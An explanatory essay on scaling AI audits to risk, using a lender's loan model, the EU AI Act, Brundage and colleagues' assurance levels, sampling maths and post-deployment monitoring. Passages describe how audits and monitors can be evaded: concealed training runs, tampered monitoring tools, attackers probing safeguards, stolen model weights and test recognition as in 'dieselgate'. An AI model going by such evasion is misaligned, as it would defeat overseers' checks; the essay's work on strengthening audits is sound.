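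Lenders may also have a reason to release early. The original Act largely exempted high-risk systems already in use when the duties began, until their design changed significantly. Cuatrecasas reports that the Omnibus keeps a grace period and clarifies who benefits from it. Depending on those terms, a loan model released in early 2027 might avoid duties that would apply to an identical one released a year later. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but it isn't based on the risk to applicants.

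### Three answers for one lender

| | Koshiyama and colleagues | Canada's rules, by analogy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier** | Medium | Level II or III | High-risk |
| **Who checks the system** | An external auditor | At least one expert reviewer | The lender |
| **What they examine** | The model's answers, applicants' data and repayment records | The questionnaire, documents and, where possible, the model | The lender's own quality management and documentation |
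| **Before release** | More information and mitigation | A published review, and at Level III a human to make each decision | A conformity assessment, from December 2027 |

The three schemes broadly treat loan decisions as too risky for a checklist, but they differ on who should assess the system. The scheme that gives it the lowest risk label, "medium", calls for an external auditor, while the AI Act allows a lender to assess its own "high-risk" system. A customer told only that the system was "high-risk" might assume that somebody independent had examined it.

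The labels also have different purposes. In the AI Act, a "high-risk" label brings extensive legal duties. Koshiyama and colleagues use "medium" to choose an access level, and suggest external auditing for almost all systems between those that need only a checklist and the most secret ones. Canada's levels mostly determine how much authority a system may have and who must approve it.

The lender's own audit meets only part of these demands. Its auditors ran thousands of applications through the whole system, which is more testing than a Canadian peer reviewer would probably do. But they all work for the lender, whereas Koshiyama and colleagues recommend an external auditor for credit scoring, and Canada's guidance advises choosing experts from outside the department. The lender could meet most of the remaining demands by giving an outside reviewer access to the test files and repayment records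 and publishing a summary of the review. That reviewer could repeat the manual check on a few hundred of the applications instead of starting again. To meet the Level III rule, the lender would also have to keep a loan officer in charge of every decision.

### Grading the audit instead of the system

Brundage and colleagues have a scheme that works differently. It concerns companies that build *frontier* AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and it grades how much confidence an audit can provide. Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, run from "limited" to "very high" assurance:

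| Level | Length | Main access | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that appear only under skilled testing, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
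| **AAL-2, moderate** | Several months or more | Partial access to key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Tampered monitoring tools, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
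| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of its statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This provides some evidence of safety but little information about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that in some other fields such work wouldn't count as an audit.

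At AAL-2, auditors gather direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff about how they really make decisions, and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they drop most of these assumptions. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company with the money and the motive to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty. It would include testing samples of hardware to destruction and paying rewards to whistleblowers.

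Much of the extra work is meant to keep auditors from judging a whole company by one part that works well. A company might have strong safeguards on its public chatbot but weaker ones on a version built for a single customer. It might also protect its website well but leave the model's files easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any safeguards. An audit of the public chatbot could be accurate and still miss both problems.

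Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty". The bottom of the range is at least plausible. The outside audit of AstraZeneca's AI governance took about 2,000 person-hours, or $300,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, and didn't include any model testing. Automation could lower the costs, although auditors might then spend the savings on more computing power for tests.

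Technology is an obstacle as well as money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with the technology of the time. With significant early investment, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though they were unsure of both dates.

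### Who should have the deepest access

Koshiyama et al. and Brundage et al. agree that a more demanding audit needs deeper access, but they would give that access to different people. Koshiyama et al. assign credit scoring and facial recognition to external auditors, algorithmic trading to either internal or external auditors, and self-driving vehicles to internal auditors. Their reason is that full access exposes trade secrets and personal data, so an outsider would need agreements on confidentiality, intellectual property and data sharing, while an employee can usually start without them.

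Brundage and colleagues require more independence as auditors get deeper access. For AAL-1, a single outside organisation that discloses its conflicts of interest is enough. AAL-2 adds accredited auditors and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and AI companies. At AAL-3, the audited company can't fund the audit, and an oversight body reads the full report. AAL-4 requires several teams that are independent of one another, and probably the involvement of a government.

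Koshiyama and colleagues think external auditors can work at the sixth of their seven access levels, where they can retrain a model without knowing its type. They reserve only the seventh level for insiders, but they recommend that level for the riskiest systems. The people with the most to lose from a bad finding would therefore have the least independent auditors.

Brundage and colleagues have the better argument when outsiders must rely on the result. A sceptic may be able to repeat an auditor's ordinary queries to a chatbot, but nobody outside can check a conclusion that rests on secret training records, so the auditor's independence is one of the few reasons to believe it. The concern about secrets is real, but secure rooms and confidentiality agreements address much of it. An organisation that can't arrange those could have its own auditors do the full examination and an outsider choose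 and repeat some of the tests. That would be weaker than an independent audit, since insiders would still control what the outsider saw.

### What the assurance levels leave open

A company with a high assurance level may still be unsafe, because auditors could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. The assurance level describes the audit, whereas Canada's Level IV describes the system, and whoever decides on release needs to know both. If the lender told its managers only that the model was at Level III, they wouldn't know whether the auditors had spent two days on it or two months.

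Brundage and colleagues offer only a partial rule for matching audits to risk. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might mean those that came within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. This rule sorts companies by the capability of their systems, and capability, like sector, is a proxy for risk. A less capable system could still do more harm if a hospital relied on it for emergency decisions.

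They suggest that lower assurance may be enough when a mistake by the auditors would do little damage, and that higher assurance makes more sense for the risks that worry people most or when a company has strong incentives to cut corners. They deliberately don't say which risk needs which level. None of the other three schemes sets a level of confidence that an auditor must reach before a system in a given tier can go into use.

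## How much auditing a given risk justifies

The lender can use its tier to work out what kind of audit to arrange, but not how many files its auditors should read. To choose between, say, 200 and 20,000, it has to compare the cost of extra testing with the harm that testing is likely to prevent.

### The argument for scaling

The case for auditing riskier systems more heavily has four premises:

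1. Auditing is expensive, and there are few auditors.
2. More auditing lowers the chance of missing a serious fault.
3. A missed fault costs more when a system's decisions can do more harm.
4. Anyone with a limited audit budget should spend it where it prevents the most expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

If these are true, riskier systems should usually get more auditing. An exception would be a dangerous system that its owner will release regardless of what the auditors find, because the audit would prevent nothing.

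Auditors are in short supply. Lam and colleagues note that many organisations rely on dozens to hundreds of algorithms, and Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the supply of auditors among the most urgent challenges for frontier AI. Workplace safety inspection faces a similar shortage. According to Conversable Economist's *improving regulatory targeting the osha example* (2024), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit fewer than 1% of them.

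OSHA's inspections also provide evidence that targeting works. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme that allocated some inspections at random. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, and nearly that many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. This is encouraging for risk tiers, because they estimate how much harm a system could do rather than how much an audit would reduce it. But nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI audits, so the case for scaling them with risk relies mostly on calculation.

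### When to stop testing

The four premises imply that an organisation should keep adding audit effort until the cost of the next piece of work equals the expected harm it averts. Financial auditors reason similarly. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the American body that oversees company auditors, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong decision.

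For a single fault and a series of random tests, the rule is easy to write down:

Value of test number n = q × H × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

Here q is the chance that the fault is present, H is the harm it would do if the auditors missed it, and p is the share of cases in which it shows up. The last term is the chance that every earlier test missed the fault. The formula assumes that the organisation repairs any fault the auditors find.

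Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lender's system has a fault affecting 1% of applications, and reading a file costs $20. The auditors should stop when the next file is worth less than $20:

| Harm if the auditors miss the fault | Files worth reading |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 230 |
| $1 million | 459 |
| $10 million | 688 |

The number of files auditors should read rises with the harm, but much more slowly. Each tenfold increase in harm adds 229 files, because each clean file makes the next one less likely to reveal a fault. Greater harm also justifies looking for rarer faults. If the fault affected only 0.1% of applications, the auditors should read one file when the harm is $100,000 and 4,603 when it is $10 million. A high-risk audit should therefore cover more kinds of fault as well as more files.

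The rule requires somebody to put a dollar value on harm, and people will disagree about the figure for losing a home. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The lender pays for the audit, but its applicants bear most of the harm. If the total harm were $10 million and $1 million of it fell on the lender, a lender that counted only its own losses would stop at 459 files instead of 688. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the minimum.

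### The financial auditors' model

Financial auditors usually start from the risk they are willing to accept and work backwards to the number of tests. In PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), *audit risk* is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts containing a material misstatement, which is a mistake large enough to matter. A common way to express the model is:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

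For the lender, *inherent risk* is the chance that the system has a serious fault before anyone checks it. *Control risk* is the chance that the engineers' own checks fail to catch the fault, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditors also miss it. The auditors can do little about the first two during the audit, but they can lower detection risk by testing more.

Suppose the lender wants an audit risk of 5%, and its engineers catch half of all serious faults, so the control risk is 0.5. If the auditors set inherent risk at the maximum of 1.0, they can accept a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%. If they set inherent risk at 0.4, they can accept a detection risk of 25%. The probability that n random tests all miss a fault that appears in 1% of cases is 0.99 to the power n. The auditors therefore need about 230 tests if inherent risk is 1.0 and 138 if it is 0.4.

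Cheaper checks can replace some of these tests. The sampling standard also includes a factor for the chance that an auditor's other procedures miss the fault. If a review of the lender's documents would miss only 30% of serious faults, the file tests could have a detection risk of 33% even with inherent risk at 1.0, and the auditors would need 110 files instead of 230.

The European Union has applied the same model to algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Auditors must assess inherent, control and detection risk for each legal duty before they design their tests. If the company's controls are weak, auditors should combine several methods, including tests of the system itself. The regulation also gives them access to algorithmic systems and testing environments, which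 is much more than the process-only access that Koshiyama and colleagues inferred from the underlying Digital Services Act. It requires "high but not absolute" assurance but doesn't express this as a percentage.

PCAOB warns that the multiplication isn't meant to be a complete formula, and the accountant Donald Leslie found a deeper problem with it. As Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, points out, it gives the chance that a fault exists and everybody misses it. A manager reading a clean audit report needs to know how likely a fault is now that nobody has found one. His correction divides by all the ways in which an audit can come out clean:

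Chance of a fault after a clean audit = (IR × CR × DR) ÷ (IR × CR × DR + 1 − IR)

The letters stand for inherent, control and detection risk. With the lender's values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, the chance of a fault is 7.7%, not the 5% that the simple formula gives. To bring it down to 5%, the auditors would need 184 tests instead of 138. At an inherent risk of 0.9, they would need 443 instead of 219. The simple formula understates the work most for the riskiest systems, so auditors who rely on it will increase their effort too little as risk rises.

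At an inherent risk of 1.0, the corrected chance is 100% however many tests the auditors run, because 1.0 means they were already certain that a fault exists. Auditors who use 1.0 as a cautious default don't mean that they are certain, but they should use a lower figure when calculating how much confidence a clean result deserves.

### How many clean tests are enough

Auditors can also calculate how many tests they need without estimating inherent risk at all. If they want 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below p, and they find no errors, the number of random tests must satisfy:

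n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from requiring that a system with an error rate of p have at most a 5% chance of passing all n tests.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The first row matches the sampling standard's example, in which 60 clean items are enough for a tolerable error rate of 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean items an auditor needs is about three divided by the tolerable error rate.

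The lender's auditors did find errors, so they need a different calculation. In their final round, they found 11 serious errors in 2,000 applications, against a limit of 1%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would produce 11 or fewer only about 2% of the time, so the result is convincing evidence that the true rate is below the limit. But the lender's criterion would also have accepted 19 errors, or 0.95%, and a system with a true rate of 1% would produce 19 or fewer almost half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the auditors should accept no more than 12 errors in a sample of this size. The lender would do well to add this requirement to the criterion before the next audit.

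The workload becomes unmanageable when auditors test many small groups separately. Suppose the lender wants to rule out a 1% error rate for men and women in each of four age bands and five types of employment. That makes 40 groups, so the auditors need at least 11,960 files. At half an hour each, reading them would take 5,980 hours, roughly three times as long as AstraZeneca's entire governance audit. If one group made up 0.5% of applicants, the auditors would have to draw about 59,800 applications at random to get 299 from that group. They could draw far fewer by selecting applications from each group deliberately, but they would still have to read 299 per group.

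Very rare harms are just as difficult to test for. Ruling out an error rate of 0.01% takes 29,956 tests, which would be about three years of applications if the lender received 10,000 a year. An error at that rate would affect one applicant a year, and the lender might reasonably leave it to its complaints staff. But a system that makes 100 million decisions a year would harm 10,000 people at the same rate, so its auditors would have a strong reason to run all the tests.

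Auditors can often find a rare fault faster by guessing where it might be and testing for it directly. But such a test doesn't measure how often the fault occurs, and it works only for faults that somebody has imagined.

The formula also assumes the tester recognises every error. If the lender's reviewers overlooked one serious error in five, they would need 373 clean files instead of 299. They would miss some faults however many files they read. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who checks a company's recorded debts and so can't find the debts it left out. Similarly, the lender's auditors could read every application on file without finding the people who gave up because the form lost their answers.

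### When the tests don't resemble real use

Random tests give a reliable error rate only if the system handles similar cases in use. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) shows how wrong the estimate can be otherwise. Ma and Zhao studied *surrogate models*, which predict the results of expensive experiments so that researchers can choose a promising design without testing every option. Their tasks involved choosing the settings or structure of a machine-learning model. They had the real results for all 17,353 possible choices, so they could check every prediction.

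A conventional audit of a surrogate model tests it on random designs and measures how often it overrates them by more than a set tolerance. Ma and Zhao trained two models with the same method on the same task, and this audit gave them nearly identical rates of 0.247 and 0.252. They then had each model repeatedly choose the best of 1,000 designs. The first model never overrated its choice by more than the tolerance, but the second always did.

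The difference was in where the mistakes fell. Overrating mediocre designs does no damage if the model still ranks a good one first, but a model that overrates the designs at the top of its list will pick one of them every time. A random audit counts both kinds of mistake equally, even though the user sees only the model's first choice.

Ma and Zhao propose auditing the whole procedure. In each round, the auditor draws a set of designs, lets the model choose one, and checks that choice against the real result. About 300 rounds without a failure show with 95% confidence that the model's choice fails less than 1% of the time. To give the same guarantee for a choice among 100 designs, a random audit would have to show that the error rate is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 tests.

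Across 432 models, the results of 120 such rounds had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how good the models' selections were, compared with 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the task, for a standard measure of accuracy. The pair with rates of 0 and 1 is an extreme case, and a lender that approves half its applicants is much less selective than a model that picks one design in 1,000. But the hospital algorithm that put forward patients above the 97th percentile was fairly selective, so its auditors needed to examine those at the top of the list.

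The result also limits how far auditors can save money by grouping similar systems. If two models built in the same way can behave so differently, a clean audit of one is weak evidence about the other. The lender couldn't use this year's audit to vouch for a model it retrains next year with the same method.

### Objections to weighing harm against cost

Scaling need not neglect slight harms to very large numbers of people, provided that H in the rule for stopping covers everyone affected and not just one typical customer. The lender's reminder texts seem trivial beside its loan decisions, but if a fault sent the wrong date to 2 million customers of a large bank and each paid a $3 late fee, the total would be $6 million. Financial auditors also consider combined effects, asking whether misstatements matter "individually or in combination", as PCAOB puts it.

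Widespread faults also take fewer tests to find. If the fault affected 5% of messages, the auditors would need only 59 clean tests to rule it out, so even a light audit would be worth the money. Adding up the harm can't settle whether enough late fees could ever be as bad as one lost home. People who think they couldn't should work out how much auditing is justified by the total harm and how much by the worst harm to one person, then choose the larger amount.

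Heavy audits might also keep useful systems out of use, as Koshiyama and colleagues fear in medicine. An organisation should therefore weigh the harm from delay against the harm an audit would prevent. Suppose a hospital tool would save two lives a month but has a 20% chance of a fault that would kill 50 people before anyone noticed. A three-month audit that catches 90% of such faults would save an expected nine lives, while the delay would lose six, so the audit is worth doing. Another three months of testing that raised the detection rate to 99% would save less than one more expected life and lose another six, so the hospital should stop after the first audit.

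This reply depends on an honest estimate of the benefits, and developers have a reason to exaggerate them. Auditors should therefore test the claim that the tool saves two lives a month as carefully as they test for faults. Otherwise the developer of any dangerous system could avoid a long audit by promising large enough benefits.

General-purpose models are harder to grade because they have no single use. The same chatbot might help one person write a birthday card and another decide whether to go to hospital. Brundage and colleagues grade the audit instead, and want it to cover four kinds of risk across the whole company: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. A company that builds a product on the model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about loans, could then audit only that use.

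This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't make the sample-size formula valid for a general-purpose model, because auditors can't randomly sample its uses without knowing their full range. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for failures instead of meeting them by chance. If a safeguard fails on 0.01% of independent attempts, somebody who makes 29,956 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. An auditor would need the same number of tests without a failure to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. For deliberate misuse, the auditor should therefore estimate how much effort an attack takes, not how often the safeguard fails for an average user.

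### Grading a system before anyone has examined it

Scaling an audit to risk is partly circular, because an organisation must estimate the risk before doing the audit that would reveal it. The lender could have rated its system's inherent risk as low because the form and the model worked well separately, and then run too few tests to find the income error.

Auditors can partly solve this by revising the estimate as they go. The PCAOB requires auditors to change their risk assessment when they find more misstatements than they had assumed, and to consider changing other tests that relied on it. The European Commission likewise wants auditors of platforms to adjust their methods to new findings. At the 2.3% error rate that the lender's auditors eventually found, a cheap first round of perhaps 60 applications would have had about a 75% chance of revealing at least one serious error.

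This works only if the first round includes some real testing, which a system in the lowest tier may never get.

The developers may also have chosen the low tier on purpose. For example, the lender could say that its model only advises the loan officers, even if they approve everything it recommends. Leslie reports a similar worry among American accountants in the 1980s, when some members of a task force feared that auditors under competitive pressure would assume a low inherent risk to justify doing less work. Leslie shared the concern but still thought auditors had to consider inherent risk.

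*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers people who may misreport their circumstances to get a benefit, and an authority that can pay to check some of them. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), also theoretical, a developer shifts its repair work in response to what the auditor measures. If the lender's engineers knew that auditors would look only at the approval ratio, they might neglect the refusal letters.

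The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer assign the tier. A regulator, or a large company with many systems, could also audit some low-tier systems at random. Suppose a company has 200 low-tier systems, ten of which belong in a higher tier. If it audits 20 at random, it has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten. Each misgraded system has only a 10% chance of being audited, so random audits are better at revealing that grading is unreliable than at catching every error. When auditors find a misgraded system, they should recheck the others that the same team graded.

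Random audits can also discourage cheating, but the penalty has to be large. If a company saves $100,000 by choosing a lower risk tier and has a 5% chance of being audited, it gains on average from cheating unless the penalty is more than $2 million. The regulator could audit more systems instead, but it shouldn't aim to stop all cheating. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that audits people who game its decisions. It finds that deterring all of them is optimal only as the cost of an audit approaches zero, because the people who lose least when caught are the last to stop.

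Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose using sampling to test whether staff at an AI company understand its research. Auditors would choose pieces of research and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. The researchers argue that a sample can reveal a systematic lack of understanding with modest resources. They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, citing experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked them more thoroughly. It might also make developers who grade their own systems more careful.

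Random audits would also improve the estimates used to scale audits to risk. The lender's inherent risk of 0.4 and the 20% chance of a fault used to calculate how many files to read are both guesses. If a regulator audited enough randomly chosen systems in each tier, it could replace such guesses with the share of systems that had serious faults. OSHA's random inspections similarly allowed Johnson and colleagues to estimate how many injuries an inspection prevents.

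## Linking tests after deployment to the audit's goals

No matter how many files the lender's auditors read before release, they can vouch only for the system they tested and the kind of people applying at the time, and both will change.

### Why a clean result expires

*Drift* is a change over time in the data, the users or the system that makes earlier test results unreliable. It can happen even if nobody changes the model. Suppose the lender's system wrongly decides 0.4% of applications from people with steady pay and 4% from people with irregular earnings. If 4% of applicants have irregular earnings, the overall error rate is 0.54%, close to the 0.55% the auditors found. If a delivery company then hires thousands of casual riders and the share of applicants with irregular earnings rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 1.12%, above the lender's 1% limit.

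Users also adapt to a system, or find uses for it that nobody intended. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The lender's applicants might adapt by leaving a question about other debts blank because a website advises it.

The system also changes when engineers retrain the model, a supplier updates the online form, or the marketing department starts using the score to decide who gets a credit card offer. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) note that many AI systems use a fairly static model with periodic updates, while others keep learning in use and can become unpredictable. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about frontier AI may become partly misleading "within days or weeks".

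### Carrying the criteria into use

The lender could repeat the whole audit every few months, but this would be expensive, and a fault could still go unnoticed between audits. It would do better to carry each audit criterion into use. Before release, it decides what to measure, where the data will come from, what result sets off an alarm, who is responsible and what that person must then do:

| | Serious errors | Approval gap | Reasons for refusal |
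|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit criterion** | At most 1% of decisions | A ratio of at least 0.8 | A usable reason in every refusal |
| **Measure** | Share of reviewed decisions that are wrong | Approval rate of the worse-off group divided by the other group's | Share of refusal letters with a usable reason |
| **Data source** | 100 decided applications a month, drawn at random and read in full | A log of every decision, with each applicant's group | An automatic check of every letter, plus the letters in the 100 files |
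| **Alarm threshold** | Strong evidence that the rate is above 1% | Strong evidence that the ratio is below 0.8 | One letter without a usable reason |
| **Person responsible** | Head of lending | Head of compliance | Head of customer service |
| **Required action** | Loan officers take over all decisions until a fix passes a fresh review | Loan officers recheck every refusal until a fix passes a repeat test | Send a corrected letter and search earlier letters for the same fault |

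Before release, the lender could respond to a failure by not releasing the system. Afterwards, it needs a remedy that works while the system is running, and it has to keep that remedy available. If the lender dismisses its loan officers to save money, nobody can take over when an alarm goes off.

Malta has built this requirement into a certification scheme run by the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme, which is voluntary unless another authority or law requires it. The paper is an insider account, since Ellul chaired the authority. In 2021, each certified system needed a technical administrator who could halt it and return it to an older version of the model, so developers had to save copies regularly.

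The Maltese scheme also calls for a "harness", software that checks inputs and outputs against limits declared in advance. The lender's harness could hold back any application with a monthly income above 20,000 until somebody checks it. This limit would have caught the yearly salary of 24,000 that the lender's system might have read as monthly pay. It would probably have missed the weekly wage of 500, because 500 is a low but possible monthly income, so the lender would still need the file reviews.

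The alarm for refusal letters is simple because the criterion allows no exceptions, but an alarm for the approval ratio is harder to set because the ratio varies by chance, depending on who happens to apply. Suppose the lender gets 10,000 applications a year, half from each group, and the true ratio stays at 0.82, the figure in the final round of tests. The measured ratio would still fall below 0.8 in about 35% of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm that went off that often.

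*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* proposes treating auditing as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". An auditor estimates the risk that a live system is breaking a requirement, and somebody intervenes when that risk is too high. The paper sets out a direction for research and doesn't test a complete system of this kind. It also lists six things to audit after release, including how people use a system's output. The lender's three criteria don't cover that use. Its complaints staff might uphold every refusal because they trust the score, so the lender should also track how often they overturn refusals.

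### Late outcomes and managed figures

File reviewers can find a serious error within weeks, because they judge each decision by the lender's rules. Repayment takes much longer to measure. The lender can watch for early signs, such as payments missed in the first three months, but it should compare loans of the same age. Suppose 60 of its 1,000 older loans are in arrears, a rate of 6%. If it makes 1,000 new loans and ten fall into arrears in the first few weeks, the rate for all loans drops to 3.5%, even if the new borrowers eventually do worse.

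The lender also can't tell from early arrears which borrowers are falling behind on the rent to repay the loan. If the managers required the lender to ask new borrowers about this as a condition of release, the answers need an alarm threshold too. In the telephone survey before release, 2% of past borrowers admitted falling behind on the rent for this reason, so the lender could set the alarm to go off when there is strong evidence that the rate among new borrowers is higher.

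A system that refused nearly everybody could still have an excellent repayment record, so the reviewers' 100 files must include refusals.

Staff may also manipulate the figures. The head of lending is responsible for the error rate, so reviewers in the same department may be tempted to call a doubtful decision sound. The auditors can test for this by adding files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. They should draw the sample after the system has made its decisions, so that nobody can take extra care over the sampled files. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* mentions the Volkswagen "dieselgate" scandal, in which cars recognised an emissions test and polluted less during it.

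The approval ratio is easier to manipulate without falsifying anything. Staff could talk doubtful applicants from one group out of applying, which would keep refusals out of the figures. They could also approve these applicants for loans too small to be useful. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would see an improvement, so the log should include enquiries that didn't lead to an application and the amounts people asked for and received.

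### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single use. The tester chooses a sample size in advance and accepts, say, a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the lender ran such a test on new files every month, and the true error rate stayed exactly at the 1% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% over one year and 71% over two.

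The lender could make each test stricter than the last. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tried a correction that halves the permitted risk of a false alarm with each new batch of data. This keeps the total risk below 5%, but by the twelfth month the lender could easily miss a real fault, because it would need a result that chance alone produces about once in 82,000 tests.

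Chugg and colleagues propose treating the test as a series of bets. They compare two groups, but the same method works for a limit on errors. Imagine a sceptic who believes that the lender's error rate is above 1%. She starts with a score of 1, which represents her money, and bets all of it on each file:

New score = old score × [ 1 + λ × (x − 0.01) ]

Here x is 1 if the reviewers find a serious error and 0 if the decision is sound, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the result changes her score. If λ is 2, each serious error multiplies her score by 2.98 and each sound decision multiplies it by 0.98. At a true error rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2.98 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so she can't expect her score to grow, and at a lower rate she can expect it to shrink.

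The alarm goes off if her score reaches 20. In a fair game, a player who starts with 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, she could profit on average by stopping at 20, which a fair game doesn't allow. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 5% however long the test runs, so staff can check the score after every file.

If the true error rate rises to 3%, reviewers will find about seven errors in 230 files. The score will then be 2.98⁷ × 0.98²²³, or about 23, so it takes roughly 230 files to trigger the alarm. Luck could easily halve or double that number, and three errors in the first 16 files would be enough to trigger it.

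If reviewers check 100 files a month, 230 reviews take about ten weeks, during which the system would wrongly decide nearly 60 applications. At 400 files a month, it would wrongly decide about 14 before the alarm. If reviewers miss one serious error in five, a true rate of 3% looks like 2.4%, and the alarm is delayed until about 460 files have been reviewed.

The lender also has to choose the size of the bet, λ. Setting λ to 2 is close to ideal for detecting an error rate of 3%, but if the rate is 2%, the alarm would take about 1,470 files to go off. Setting λ to 1 would cut that to about 770. If the rate is 1.5%, the score tends to shrink with λ at 2, so the alarm may never go off even though the system is breaking its criterion.

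A fixed bet also reacts slowly to a rise in errors after a long clean period. After 1,000 files at an error rate of 0.55%, the score would typically be below 0.000001. If the rate then rose to 3%, the alarm would take about 1,300 more files. To avoid this, the lender could divide the starting score into twelve equal parts, start a new test with one part each month, and add up the scores. The chance of a false alarm from the year's tests would still be at most 5%, and a test that started when the rate rose would need about 420 files.

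Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts the bet after every result. They prove that this method takes roughly as long to detect a gap after it opens as it would if the gap had been there from the start. In their experiments on credit-default, census and health-insurance data, it almost always detected unfairness sooner than the ordinary tests did at the same rate of false alarms.

The lender can use betting for its approval ratio as well, by taking one applicant from each group at a time:

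New score = old score × [ 1 + λ × (0.8a − b) ]

Here a is 1 if the system approved the applicant from the group with the higher approval rate and 0 if it refused them, and b is defined the same way for the applicant from the other group. If approval rates were 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.7, a test with λ set to 0.15 would raise the alarm after about 670 applicants from each group. That would take less than two months of applications and would not require anyone to read individual files.

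### What the lender has to record

Developers often don't record what these tests need. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It counted how often the projects used functions from 20 software libraries for purposes such as privacy, fairness and explaining decisions. Of 5,733 uses, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. The projects' logs didn't generally include measures of fairness between groups, the strength of privacy protection or how much each input contributed to a decision.

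These counts don't show how much effort the developers put into each area, because a single privacy feature may call the same library hundreds of times. The researchers also chose projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, so ordinary projects may record even less. They drew up a list of what developers should log and asked practitioners about it, but only 22 of them (0.8%) replied.

For each decision, the lender's auditors would need the application as the applicant typed it, the figures that reached the model, the score, the cut-off, the letter, and the versions of the form and model. They would also need the applicant's group, stored where the model can't use it. Keeping both the typed and the converted income would quickly reveal if the weekly-pay error returned. Malta's scheme requires a similar record, kept in a "forensic node". This secure store is separate from the harness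 and saves inputs, outputs and any data that help explain a result.

Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, advise starting with the auditor's questions when deciding what to log. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to get accurate and relevant records for answering concrete questions about a system. The lender might ask, "Which version of the model refused this applicant?" and then work out which records would answer that. It would also store less personal data this way than if it logged everything and decided later what to do with it.

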